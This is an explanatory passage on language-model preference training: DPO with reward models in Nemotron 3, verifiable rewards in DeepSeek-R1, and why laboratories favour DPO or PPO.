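Nemotron 3 shows that developers can use DPO and a reward model together. The reward model's scores supply comparisons that human labellers never made, but these comparisons also carry over the reward model's errors.

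Developers can train a model without a learned reward when the problems have checkable answers. Zeng and colleagues report that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rewarded solutions that passed test cases or matched known answers. Training on these rewards alone produced a model that mixed languages in its responses, so they added supervised and preference-based stages to the final version's training. Learned preferences are therefore still useful for qualities that a program cannot check.

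People use DPO mainly because it is simpler and takes less compute and memory, since it needs no reward model in memory and generates no text during training. Lambert thinks it works especially well in recipes that draw data from many teacher models, as Olmo 3's did, but that it leads to a solid model rather than the best one. On this view, leading laboratories use DPO less because they have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. This is an informed opinion about incentives, and it fits the small but consistent lead for PPO in the trial by Ivison and colleagues. Laboratories also choose a method based on their budget, existing software and the kind of data they have, so the popularity of either method is poor evidence about whether the two share an optimum.
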